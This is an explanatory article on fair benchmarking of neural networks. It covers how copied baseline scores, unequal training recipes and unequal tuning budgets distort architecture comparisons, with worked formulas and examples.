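# Fair benchmarking of neural architectures: retraining every baseline under one protocol

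## What does a benchmark of two neural networks compare?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into a prediction by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using adjustable quantities called weights, then passes its outputs, called activations, to the next layer. The network's architecture consists of its layers, how they connect and what each one computes. Researchers who propose a new architecture usually argue that it scores better than its predecessors on a benchmark.

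*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, a dataset with a standard split into training and evaluation data, a metric, and a public ranking. In the MNIST benchmark, the problem is to name the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image, and the metric is the share of correct answers. Current methods reach about 99.87 per cent.

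### From weights to a score

Training starts with random weights and changes them in many small steps. Each step computes the loss, a measure of how far the predictions are from the right answers, on a batch of examples. The optimiser, the rule for updating the weights, then moves them slightly in a direction that should lower the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move. It is a hyperparameter, a setting chosen before training starts. Other hyperparameters include the schedule on which the learning rate falls, the number of passes over the data, and the amount of random cropping or flipping of training images. The optimiser and the hyperparameters make up the training recipe, which is everything about training except the architecture and the data.

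Researchers split the data into three sets. They use the training set to update the weights, the validation set to pick hyperparameters and decide when to stop training, and the test set only for the final score. They keep the sets separate because networks can overfit. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) explains that many of the complicated relationships a large network learns from limited data are sampling noise, which is present in the training set but not in new data. Training loss can then keep falling while performance on new examples gets worse.

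For classification the usual metric is accuracy, the share of test examples with a correct prediction, or its complement, the error rate. Language models assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and their usual metric is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

The expression in the outer brackets is the average loss over N tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50. Lower perplexity is better. Because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, the same fall in loss reduces perplexity more when the loss is high. A fall from 4.1 to 4.0 takes perplexity from 60.3 to 54.6, while a fall from 3.1 to 3.0 takes it from 22.2 to 20.1.

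A test score is an estimate of how a network would perform on the whole population its test examples come from. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the average error over the test examples the empirical error, and the average over the population the expected error. The empirical error can stand in for the expected error if the test data are independent of the models, the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Under these conditions, they argue, scores can even support conclusions about architectures, but only for that learning problem and against those competitors. Meeting the conditions makes each trained network's score a reliable estimate, but it doesn't identify which of the differences between two networks produced the gap in their scores.

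Chance also affects the comparison. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. In *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019) trained eight architectures repeatedly on MNIST, changing only the seed, and the ranking varied greatly from one trial to the next. The ranking was more stable on CIFAR-100, a harder set of small photographs.

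### Dropout and weight decay

Regularisation refers to measures against overfitting. Dropout and weight decay are the two measures that matter most for retrained baselines, and the same value of either can mean different things in different papers.

Dropout switches off a random part of the network at every training step. The textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Dropout* gives the modern form, in which each activation h becomes

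h′ = m · h / (1 − p), where m is 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 with probability p.

Here p is the dropout rate, and each training step uses a new mask of ones and zeros. Dividing by 1 − p keeps the average at h, since (1 − p) · h/(1 − p) + p · 0 = h. At test time there is no mask or division.

In a layer with four activations, (2, 1, 4, 3), and p = 0.5, one training step might draw the mask (1, 0, 1, 0). Dividing by 0.5 doubles the activations that remain, so the next layer receives (4, 0, 8, 0), which sums to 12, while the full layer sums to 10. Another step might draw (0, 1, 0, 1), giving (0, 2, 0, 6) and a sum of 8. Over all sixteen possible masks, the sum averages 10, the same as at test time. Without the division, the training average would be 5, and the next layer's inputs would be twice as large on average at test time.

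The dropout rate p controls the amount of noise in training. The variance of h′ is h² · p/(1 − p), so the sum in the example has a standard deviation of about 5.5 at p = 0.5 and about 1.8 at p = 0.1. Srivastava and colleagues think the noise helps by stopping units from adapting to one another's mistakes in ways that work on the training data but fail on other data. With too much noise, the network cannot fit even the training set.

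Anyone copying a dropout setting from a paper has to check whether it is the probability of keeping a unit or of dropping it. In the 2014 paper, p is the probability of *keeping* a unit, and some of the MNIST experiments use 0.8 for the inputs. Entering 0.8 as the dropout rate in a present-day library would drop 80% of the inputs instead of 20%. The original method also left the activations unscaled in training and multiplied the weights by p at test time. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every framework now rescales during training instead. The 2014 paper describes the two methods as equivalent, given suitable changes to learning rates and initial weights. The textbook also warns that dropout stays active during the test if a user forgets to switch the network to evaluation mode.

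Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, write the update as

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ) · θₜ − α · ∇fₜ(θₜ)

where θ stands for the weights, α for the learning rate, ∇f for the gradient (the slope of the loss on the current batch) and λ for the rate of decay. With λ = 0.001, a weight that the data never push on loses a tenth of a per cent of its size per step, and about 63 per cent over a thousand steps.

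Under plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, weight decay is the same as L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty of (λ/2α) · ‖θ‖² to the loss. Popular software libraries came to call both "weight decay". Loshchilov and Hutter proved that the equivalence does not hold for optimisers such as Adam, which scales each weight's step according to the size of its past gradients. Adam scales the penalty's gradient in the same way, so weights with large gradients shrink less than they would under weight decay. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reports that the equivalence also fails for gradient descent with momentum, another common optimiser.

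Loshchilov and Hutter's remedy, AdamW, shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version in which each step subtracts the learning rate times λ times the weight, and a typical λ for language models is 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.0003, this removes 0.003 per cent of a weight per step, whereas the same λ in the formula above would remove 10 per cent. Two papers can therefore both report "weight decay 0.1" but have regularised their networks to very different degrees.

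### The score as a function

A score depends on five things at once, and it helps to write it that way:

score = s(A, R, D, z, T)

A is the architecture, R the recipe, D the training and validation data, z the seed and T the test procedure. The test procedure includes the test examples, the metric and any preparation of the inputs. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller model in which the hyperparameter search is itself partly random, and treats the final number as "the realization of a random variable". It also counts details of the architecture among the hyperparameters, but a comparison of architectures needs separate letters for the architecture and the other hyperparameters.

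The claim that architecture A₁ is better than A₀ concerns the first argument of the function. It requires s(A₁, R, D, z, T) to beat s(A₀, R, D, z, T) with recipe, data and test procedure controlled, and with the seed averaged out over several runs. What a paper often has instead is a new architecture under a new recipe against an old architecture under an old one. Leaving out the other arguments, that difference splits in two:

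s(A₁, R₁) − s(A₀, R₀) = [s(A₁, R₁) − s(A₀, R₁)] + [s(A₀, R₁) − s(A₀, R₀)]

The first bracket measures the effect of the new architecture under the new recipe. The second measures the effect of the new recipe on the old architecture and does not depend on A₁.

The dropout paper shows how large the second bracket can be. Srivastava and colleagues trained one network, with hidden layers of 1,024, 1,024 and 2,048 units, on MNIST under six regularisation schemes, tuning each on a validation set. Test error was 1.62 per cent with L2 regularisation and 1.05 per cent with dropout plus a cap on the size of the weights entering each unit. A much wider network in the same paper, with two layers of 8,192 units, reached 0.95 per cent with dropout and the cap. Of the 0.67-point gain from 1.62 to 0.95, roughly 0.57 points come from the regularisation and 0.10 from the architecture, though someone who compared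 only those two results might well credit the width.

Even this split holds only for one recipe. Srivastava and colleagues remark that a network of that width is very hard to train well with standard regularisers, so under L2 alone the wide network might have gained nothing or done worse. Controlling R therefore means choosing between giving both networks identical settings and spending the same effort on finding good settings for each.

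The line between the architecture A and the training recipe R is partly a matter of convention. Dropout belongs to the recipe, because removing the dropout layer after training does not change what the network computes at test time. But in code, dropout is defined as a layer of the network, so a researcher who imports a published architecture can import its dropout rates too.

### Where the baseline's number comes from

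Researchers who propose a new architecture train it themselves to get its score. They can get the score of the baseline, the existing model they compare it with, from three sources, and each source lets them control different arguments of the function.

| Source of the baseline's number | Same test procedure? | Same data? | Same recipe or tuning effort? | Seed averaged out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
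| Copied score | Only by luck or common rules | Only by luck or common rules | Rarely | Only if the earlier paper did so |
| Re-evaluation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Retraining | Yes | Yes | If the protocol requires it | With several runs |

A copied score is a result quoted from an earlier paper without rerunning the experiment. Copying doesn't remove any confounds by itself, so the score is comparable with a new result only to the extent that both papers followed the same protocol, meaning the full set of rules for data splits, tuning, compute limits, number of runs and metric. The advantage of a copied score is that it usually comes from the baseline's inventors, who wanted the baseline to do well.

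Re-evaluation runs the baseline's trained weights through the new paper's test procedure. This removes differences in metric, test examples or, for language models, prompt wording, but the weights still reflect the baseline's original training recipe, data and seed. Bouthillier and colleagues (2019) distinguish a model, meaning an architecture with its standard way of drawing initial weights, from an instance, meaning one particular set of trained weights. Re-evaluation compares instances, which is the right comparison for someone choosing between two released systems. It is a poor guide to architecture because, as Türkoğlu (2026) points out in *The novelty exposed*, a study of language-model release reports, comparing complete systems reveals little about any single part when several conditions change together.

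A shared test procedure can also disadvantage one of the networks. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers that claimed reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, improved reasoning. The replicators found no improvement because the papers had reported much lower scores for the starting models than those already on record.

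Retraining means training the baseline from scratch in the comparison's own setting. Only retraining can control the data and recipe as well as the test procedure. However, the people doing the retraining often have a rival architecture to promote, and they may tune the baseline less well than its inventors did, a risk that copying avoids. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, list such selective tuning among 41 design decisions that can lead to false conclusions. They define a fair comparison as one that gives all models the same resources for tuning and computation. Weak baseline numbers are common in graph learning, where *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that 67.1 per cent of the papers it analysed gave at least one method a result significantly worse than one already on record.

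### Repeating a result and testing a conclusion

Retraining a baseline resembles reproducing a paper, but researchers use the terms for reproduction inconsistently. *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (Raff and Farris, 2022) uses "replication" for re-creating a result with the original authors' code, and "reproducibility" for an independent team reaching the same qualitative result. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reverses the two terms, building on the usage of the Association for Computing Machinery.

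Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent borrow three terms from earlier work. Methods reproducibility means that the original code gives the same results again. Results reproducibility means that a new implementation gives statistically similar values. Inferential reproducibility means that a different experimental set-up also supports the conclusion.

Rerunning a paper's own code tests the first of these. If the paper trained its two networks with different recipes, the rerun will repeat that unfair comparison. Writing new code from the paper's description is a harder test. In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, Edward Raff describes trying this for 255 papers without looking at the original code. He succeeded with 162, and found that released code was at best a weak sign that a paper would reproduce. But the goal is still to reproduce the paper's original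 result under its original conditions.

A retrained comparison tests inferential reproducibility. It puts both architectures into a new experiment under one protocol, and the result to reproduce is which one performs better. Gundersen and colleagues illustrate this with a 1998 study of MNIST that found a convolutional network, a design suited to images, better than a plain one. New code on new machines will label some images differently and produce different error rates, but the finding stands if the convolutional network is again significantly better. The test matters because it is hard to establish that the feature a paper credits for a higher score caused the improvement, a difficulty that Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) describe in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, their report on a conference's reproducibility programme.

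When a retrained comparison contradicts a paper, the paper's numbers may still be correct. The original advantage may have come from the training recipe, or the retrainers may have implemented or tuned the new architecture badly. They can check their implementation by first training the new architecture with its published recipe. If this reproduces the published score, a faulty implementation is unlikely, but they may still have tuned the architecture poorly under the new protocol.

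## What goes wrong when a baseline's score is copied from an earlier paper?

A copied score carries the earlier paper's recipe, test procedure and luck into the comparison. Suppose a new network scores 82.0 per cent, and its authors set this beside a published 80.0 for the baseline. Let subscript 1 mark the new paper's choices and subscript 0 the old paper's, and let s̄ be a score averaged over seeds. Each printed score differs from its average by some amount e. Part of e is the luck of the seed, and part is selection, which happens when authors see several scores and print the best. If both papers trained on the same data, the 2-point gap is the sum of four parts:

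- architecture: s̄(A₁, R₁, T₁) − s̄(A₀, R₁, T₁)
- recipe: s̄(A₀, R₁, T₁) − s̄(A₀, R₀, T₁)
- test procedure: s̄(A₀, R₀, T₁) − s̄(A₀, R₀, T₀)
- luck and selection: e₁ − e₀

Adding the four lines cancels the middle terms and leaves the printed gap. The table fills in the lines with invented numbers for a new paper whose authors trained for longer, tested on larger images and reported the best of five runs.

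| Network and conditions | Accuracy (%) | Change | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, as printed in the old paper | 80.0 | | |
| Baseline, averaged over seeds | 79.9 | −0.1 | Luck and selection |
| The same, under the new test procedure | 80.3 | +0.4 | Test procedure |
| Baseline retrained with the new recipe | 81.3 | +1.0 | Recipe |
| New architecture, averaged over seeds | 81.6 | +0.3 | Architecture |
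| New architecture, best of five runs, as printed | 82.0 | +0.4 | Luck and selection |

The architecture accounts for 0.3 points of the 2-point gap. Evaluating the baseline's old weights on the new test would shrink the gap to 1.6 points. Retraining the baseline with the new recipe and averaging both networks over several seeds would shrink it to 0.3 points.

Any part of the difference between the scores can also be negative. If researchers spent months tuning the baseline's training recipe but only a week tuning the new network's, the recipe part counts against the new network, and comparing it with a copied score can hide a real improvement. Different training data would add a fifth part.

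### How often researchers copy

Copying is common in reports on language models. Türkoğlu randomly sampled 40 release reports on open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. Twenty-two copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and eleven do not state whether they did. Only eight reran all the models they compared against under one set-up. Of the 22 that copied, 19 also reran some of the models, so one comparison could mix copied and rerun scores.

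The eight teams that reran baselines only re-evaluated them, so they removed only the part of the gap caused by differences in test procedure. The 40 reports make 73 claims of a new feature in architecture or training. For 19 of these, the report compares networks with and without the feature at matched model size, data and training length. For another 20, the comparison also changes other things, and for the remaining 34 there is no comparison.

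These counts are approximate. Two language models coded the reports, a third settled their disagreements, and no human checked the results. The first two agreed 82 per cent of the time on whether a report had copied scores. The sample also leaves out the least documented models, because Türkoğlu could draw only on reports linked from the documentation of a widely used code library.

For *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) annotated 769 conference papers on machine translation from 2010 to 2020. Copying scores from earlier papers was rare before 2015, but nearly 40 per cent of the papers from 2019 and 2020 included comparisons with copied scores. In the same two years, 38.5 per cent of papers claimed that a method was better based on a comparison of systems that had used different data. The researchers regard that figure as a lower bound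 because they left out doubtful cases.

Differences in the data can be so small that nobody thinks to report them. For example, many translation researchers drop very long sentences from the training set. When Marie and colleagues lowered the maximum length from 120 to 60 word pieces, an English–German system's score fell from 30.9 to 26.6 on BLEU, the standard metric, which measures overlap with a human translation. They also point out that copying a score rules out a significance test, because the test requires the old system's translations and the old paper gives only the score.

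Some authors copy results without telling readers. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a method for rebalancing datasets rather than of neural architectures, describes a paper whose results are identical to an earlier paper's on all nine datasets the two share. The later paper mentions the shared datasets but not the copying.

### One network, two tests

Differences in test procedure can change a score by more than the gap between competing systems. Marie and colleagues applied common text clean-up steps, such as splitting off punctuation, to one system's Japanese–English translations and to the references. BLEU rose from 25.5 to as much as 27.8 without any change to the system. By comparison, Liao, Taori and colleagues report in *Are We Learning Yet?* that the top two systems on one translation benchmark were 0.14 BLEU apart.

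A language model's score depends heavily on how the scoring software finds the answer in the model's output. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) tested the same model on the same civics questions under two extraction rules. The model scored 20.8 per cent when the software searched the output for anything resembling an answer, and 93.9 per cent when it read the answer from a marked box. In one case, the search rule extracted the letter "W", which was not among the options.

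Even a careful reader of the original paper can run the wrong test, because the paper's description may not match the released code. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce LeWorldModel, a network that plans actions in simulated environments. The developers' paper describes a test with goals 100 time steps ahead and a budget of 150 steps, but their released code uses goals 25 steps ahead and a budget of 50. The developers' weights scored 84.0 per cent with the settings in the code and 14.0 per cent with those in their paper. Anyone who tested a rival network as the developers' paper describes, and copied the published score for LeWorldModel, would have given LeWorldModel a much easier task.

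People publish cases like these because they are striking, so they are a poor guide to the usual size of the problem. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) examined 152 papers on networks pretrained on satellite images. They found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark under what looked like the same protocol. The highest and lowest scores differed by a median of 0.1 points, but the gap was at least 5 points in 47 cases and at least 10 in 18. One model scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another.

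According to Corley and colleagues, changing only the seed typically moves a score by about one point, so independent reruns should differ by more than 0.1 in most cases. The small median therefore suggests that many of the matching scores are copies of one another. If so, five papers that agree on a baseline's score may rest on a single experiment.

Most language-model scores can't be checked against a second report. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected more than 100,000 published results and found that only one party had reported scores for 98.2 per cent of the model–benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same model on the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in 51.9 per cent of cases.

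### Baselines that nobody tuned

A baseline can also be weak because the people who first trained it didn't try to make it strong. The paper introducing The Well, a 15-terabyte collection of physics simulations, reported scores for four baseline networks trained with little or no tuning and for at most 12 hours per run. It presented the scores as examples produced with limited resources, but later papers used them as the scores to beat.

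Two of the four baselines are Fourier neural operators. These networks break the state of a physical system into waves of different frequencies, apply learned weights to the lowest frequencies and convert the result back. They repeat this over several layers to predict the next state. Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, tuned one of them, a variant with compressed weights. They tried tens of configurations per dataset and kept the 12-hour limit for each run. Their networks received only the current state of the system, whereas the published baselines received up to four successive states.

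The tuned network had a lower error than both published operators on 15 of 17 tasks. Going by the ratios in the paper, the median improvement over the better of the two was about 4.3-fold. On a simulation of mixing fluids, the Rayleigh–Taylor instability, the improvement was more than 75-fold, but the published baselines for this task were very weak. The error measure is scaled so that always predicting the average state gives 1.0, and those baselines all had errors above 10. A new architecture could therefore beat them by a wide margin while learning almost nothing about the fluids.

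Tuning also changed which kind of network was ahead. On ten of the tasks, a published convolutional network had beaten both published operators, but the tuned operator overtook it on five of them. The published table therefore could not show which architecture is better, since the answer depends on how much tuning each network gets. The tuned results don't show that operators are better either, because nobody had tuned the convolutional networks.

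The improvement did not come from the training recipe alone, since four of the seven settings that Pincha and colleagues varied, including the number of layers and their width, change the network itself. Each final configuration was also trained only once, so chance could explain the smaller differences, but it is unlikely to explain a 20-fold one. Pincha and colleagues also had a reason to tune well, since one of them, Anima Anandkumar, co-wrote the paper that introduced Fourier neural operators. Researchers who copy a baseline's score in order to beat it have no such reason to look for a better one.

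### Choosing among published scores

If a published baseline may be weak, an obvious remedy is to copy the best score on record instead. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* reports that 67.1 per cent of papers include at least one result significantly worse than an earlier one. This suggests that graph researchers often fail to copy the best score, although the figure depends heavily on the counting method.

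The paper-level figure counts every paper with at least one low result. Of the individual results, 16.8 per cent had a significantly better value already on record. If every result independently had that chance of being low, a paper with six results would have a 67 per cent chance of containing at least one. Both counts are accurate, but the 16.8 per cent is a better guide to how far to trust any given number in a table.

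Selection also inflates the smaller figure, because the comparison is with the best earlier value, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023) show this in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* with programs that try to predict 20 tosses of a fair coin. Each program has a 0.02 per cent chance of getting at least 18 right. Among 1,000 programs, the chance that at least one does so is 18 per cent, even though none of them can predict the tosses.

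The same effect occurs on a leaderboard. The graph study used a 5 per cent significance test, so if a method's true accuracy never changed, a single earlier score would still come out significantly higher about 2.5 per cent of the time. If twelve earlier papers had tested the method, the chance that at least one of their scores would come out significantly higher is about 16 per cent, assuming normally distributed errors of equal size. For popular baselines with a dozen or more published scores, chance alone could therefore produce a rate close to the one observed. The study did not correct for multiple comparisons, and where neither score came with a standard deviation, it counted any difference as significant.

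Some of the remaining cases may not be like-for-like comparisons, because software matched results by method name and treated a plain and a tuned version of a network as the same method. Martin Ritzert, who created the leaderboard, acknowledges that it may have listed results from different protocols together, and says that even people find it hard to judge whether results are compatible.

Two findings still suggest that many of the low baselines are real. The rate is lower on the Open Graph Benchmark, whose organisers keep a public leaderboard by hand, whereas chance alone should produce a higher rate on a benchmark with many recorded scores. The shortfalls are also often large. In 38.5 per cent of cases, replacing a paper's figure with the best recorded one closed at least half of the gap to the top of the leaderboard, although this may be a small change for a method already near the top.

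Ritzert's software recorded which results came from a paper's own training runs, but the study does not report how many of the low figures were copied and how many came from weak new runs. Careless reruns can do as much harm as copying, as they did in the reinforcement-learning papers that reported low scores for their starting models. Copying the highest published score instead favors the baseline, because it compares a new architecture's result with a rival's luckiest one. Comparing averages over several runs of both networks avoids this problem, but few published tables include enough data to calculate them for every baseline.

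### What remained after retraining

The most direct measure of the damage comes from retraining the baselines and seeing how much of an apparent gain survives. Vysyaraju, Duvvuri and colleagues (2026), in *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks*, did this with a model zoo, a library of networks stored with their accuracies. They had a language model propose new learning-rate settings for 25 image classifiers from the library, and measured each gain against the stored accuracy. For 19 of the 25, they then trained a fresh control and measured the gain again. The line that best fits the results, in percentage points, is

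gain over the retrained baseline = 0.214 × gain over the stored score − 1.9

The paper's statement that about a fifth of a gain remains after retraining comes from the slope alone, but the line also has a negative constant. According to the line, a 5-point gain over a stored score corresponds to a 0.8-point loss against a retrained baseline, and the stored gain has to exceed about 8.9 points before any gain remains. In one comparison, an apparent gain of 9.0 points became a loss of 3.9.

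The search looked for large gains over stored scores, so it found the networks whose stored scores were unusually low. Fresh controls for the four networks it selected all scored higher than the stored accuracies, by 12.8 points on average. Stored scores were not too low in general, since fresh controls for 13 networks that the search had not selected averaged 1.4 points below the stored accuracies.

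The same thing can happen without automated search. A researcher who tries a new architecture on ten benchmarks with copied baselines, then writes about the ones where it gained most, will tend to pick those with the weakest baselines. The Rayleigh–Taylor task in The Well would be a likely choice.

The one-fifth figure should not be used as a general discount on published gains, because it comes from 19 networks, only four of them selected, and one training protocol. The correlation between stored and retrained gains was 0.43, so stored gains account for less than a fifth of the variation in retrained gains. The gains also came from changing the learning rate, not the architectures. Vysyaraju and colleagues advise anyone using another platform to re-estimate the factor.

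### When copying is sound

Whether a copied score is adequate depends on what the authors want to claim and which causes of the score gap the benchmark's rules already control.

Some benchmarks could require every entrant to use the same training code, data, settings and compute limit. A copied score would then come from the same conditions as the new one, leaving only luck and selection to account for, which takes several runs per network. Someone who trained a new architecture exactly as The Well trained its baselines could fairly copy the scores it reports. The result would show how the architectures compare under that recipe, which may suit one of them badly. When Pincha and colleagues tuned the same kind of network for each dataset, the best batch size they found ranged from 1 to 64.

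A hidden test set with a common scorer removes the part of the gap caused by differences in test procedure, because entrants submit their predictions or their model and the organisers compute every score in the same way. As Møllersen and Holsbø note, it also prevents entrants from adapting their methods to the test examples if each gets only one attempt. The winner's score will still be somewhat too high, since it is the best of many. Entrants can also use whatever recipes they like, so the ranking compares trained systems and provides little evidence about architectures.

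Where the test set is public, a standard scoring tool can partly serve the same purpose. SacreBLEU, a program for computing BLEU, prints a signature recording its settings, and scores with the same signature are comparable. Marie and colleagues advise against comparing copied scores, but would accept the comparison where such a tool guarantees that both scores were computed identically. They add that a claim about a method also requires identical training, validation and test data, which no scoring tool can check.

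Copying a score is also defensible when the claim is about whole systems, as when a company chooses between two language models. It is then fine for part of the gap between the scores to come from the training recipe, but both scores still have to come from the same test.

Pincha and colleagues also used copied scores and never retrained the published baselines. Using the published scores was appropriate because they were claiming that those scores were too weak to serve as benchmarks of an architecture.

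In all these cases, readers need to know which scores are copies. Corley and colleagues propose marking every entry in a results table as rerun or copied, and giving the configuration of each rerun and the source and protocol of each copy. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on a training recipe for language models, comes close. Its main table prints scores from elsewhere in grey, and an appendix names the source of each. The appendix also shows how much a score can depend on its source. On one benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B scores 58.29 in an NVIDIA report and 45.34 on the benchmark owner's leaderboard.

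## Should every model get the same settings or the same tuning effort?

Researchers who retrain a baseline still have to choose its hyperparameters. They usually follow one of three protocols, and each answers a different question.

| Protocol | What the researchers do | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared recipe | Train all models with identical hyperparameter values | Does the new design help if someone swaps it in and changes nothing else? |
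| Equal tuning budget | Search for each model's own hyperparameters with the same effort | Which design is better after the same search? |
| Best known settings | Train each model with the best settings anyone has found for it | Which design has got further so far? |

Narang et al. and Zhao et al. each tested proposed changes to the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, using the same recipe for every variant. Melis et al. compared an older design, the LSTM, with newer ones by giving each the same tuning budget.

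The protocols can produce different winners. Suppose two networks, A and B, reach these validation losses:

| Learning rate | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.10 | 2.98 | B by 0.12 |
| 0.0003 | 3.02 | 3.06 | A by 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 3.20 | 3.40 | A by 0.20 |
| Each at its best rate | 3.02 | 2.98 | B by 0.04 |

With a shared learning rate of 0.0003, A wins. That is useful to someone who can't change the learning rate, but it doesn't make A the better architecture, since B wins at 0.0001 and also when each network gets its best rate. If A is the baseline and 0.0003 is the rate its users have settled on, sharing that rate hides B's improvement over A. If A is the new network and its inventors chose the rate to suit it, A would lose its lead once the baseline was tuned.

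Even the tuned result is provisional. B did best at the lowest rate in the table, so it might do better still at 0.00003.

Using the best known settings favours whichever network people have worked on longest. If years of experience with A had produced a schedule that lowers its loss to 2.95, A would win again, although B might improve just as much with the same attention. This protocol suits someone who has to pick a network today, but it is a poor way to test a new idea against an old one.

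### How a shared recipe can favour one model

*The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) compared a small recurrent network with a version that reads its memory differently. The task was to recall the value paired with a given key in a noisy sequence. Each run either stayed near chance or jumped to at least 90 per cent accuracy. Under the published recipe, which lowers the learning rate towards zero over 2,000 steps, the new version solved the task in 9 of 16 runs and the plain network in 3.

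Aquino-Michaels then gave the plain network a learning-rate schedule twice as long, so the rate fell more slowly, and checked it after the same 2,000 steps. It now solved the task in 11 of 16 runs. The original schedule had lowered the learning rate before many of the plain networks had begun to learn. With the full 4,000 steps, the new reading method succeeded in all 16 runs and the plain network in 13, so the new method did have an advantage, but the published recipe had made it look much larger.

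In *Tune the Baseline First* (2026), Xin examined a similar case involving weight decay. The experiments used Muon, an optimiser that adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole, whereas AdamW treats every weight separately. Xin compared constant weight decay with a scaled version that weakens as the learning rate falls. When both versions used the same setting on a very small language model, the scaled version's loss was 0.035 bits per byte of text lower, equivalent to a 1.52-fold saving in compute. After Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each version, the difference shrank to 0.0026 bits per byte and the saving to 1.03-fold.

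The shared setting applied too much decay for both versions. The scaled version applies about 27 per cent less decay over a run, which probably explains why the shared setting hurt it less. Most of the original gap therefore came from how far the setting was from each version's optimum. The small remaining gap is probably real, since the scaled version did better with all four seeds. The gap was also larger in bigger models, although Xin trained those with only one seed per setting.

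Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Efficiency Misnomer* that MobileNet and EfficientNet, two families of compact image networks, work well almost exclusively with one optimiser, RMSProp. Training them with a shared recipe that uses a different optimiser would therefore be a poor test of how good these architectures are.

Using a shared recipe takes less compute than tuning each model separately, and it prevents researchers from tuning their own network harder than its rival. Repeating the comparison under several recipes and reporting every result, as in the table for A and B, would show whether the winner depends on the recipe.

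### How much a longer search is worth

Unequal tuning can create a gap between two identical networks. Suppose each trial is one training run with randomly chosen hyperparameters, and scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Researchers run one trial of the "baseline" and 20 of the "new" network, then report the best score for each. The best of 20 scores averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the "new" network will lead by an average of 1.87 × 0.5 = 0.93 points. The average lead would be 0.58 points with five trials and 1.25 with 100, so the first few extra trials widen the gap most.

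That lead comes from hyperparameters and seeds, not from the architecture. Whatever part is due to better hyperparameters should remain when the winning settings are rerun with a new seed. If hyperparameters and seeds each account for half the variance between trials, about 0.47 points of the lead would remain on average.

Giving both networks 20 trials removes this bias when they are identical. When they differ, the winner can depend on the number of trials. Suppose network X averages 80.0 points per trial with a standard deviation of 0.5, and network Y averages 79.5 with a standard deviation of 1.0. After one trial each, X leads by 0.5 points on average. Y has the higher expected best score from the fourth trial on, and after 20 trials each, the expected best scores are 80.93 for X and 81.37 for Y.

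In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) found a reversal of this kind in real data. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression (a simple linear model) and a convolutional network on classifying the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of fewer than 10 trials, and the convolutional network did for larger budgets.

They recommend reporting the expected best score at every budget, which researchers can estimate from the trials they have already run:

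E[best of n] ≈ Σ v · ( P̂(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P̂(V < v)ⁿ )

The sum runs over the observed scores v, and P̂(V ≤ v) is the share of completed trials that scored v or less. The best score from n independent trials is at most v only if all n scores are at most v, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all n scores are below v gives the probability that the best is exactly v.

For example, suppose four trials scored 70, 72, 75 and 80. For a budget of two trials, the formula gives these scores probabilities of 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16 of being the best, so the expected best score is 76.3.

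*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this estimate is too low on average, because the formula treats the same trial as if it could be drawn twice. Averaging the better score over the six distinct pairs gives 77.0. For a budget of n trials, the paper's unbiased version gives the j-th lowest of N scores a weight of C(j−1, n−1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The correction can change which model ranks first. In one of the paper's simulations with 25 trials per model, the original formula on average put the wrong text classifier ahead for budgets of 20 to 25 trials.

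Both formulas assume that researchers pick hyperparameters at random. They don't work for tuning by hand, where each trial depends on the results of earlier ones.

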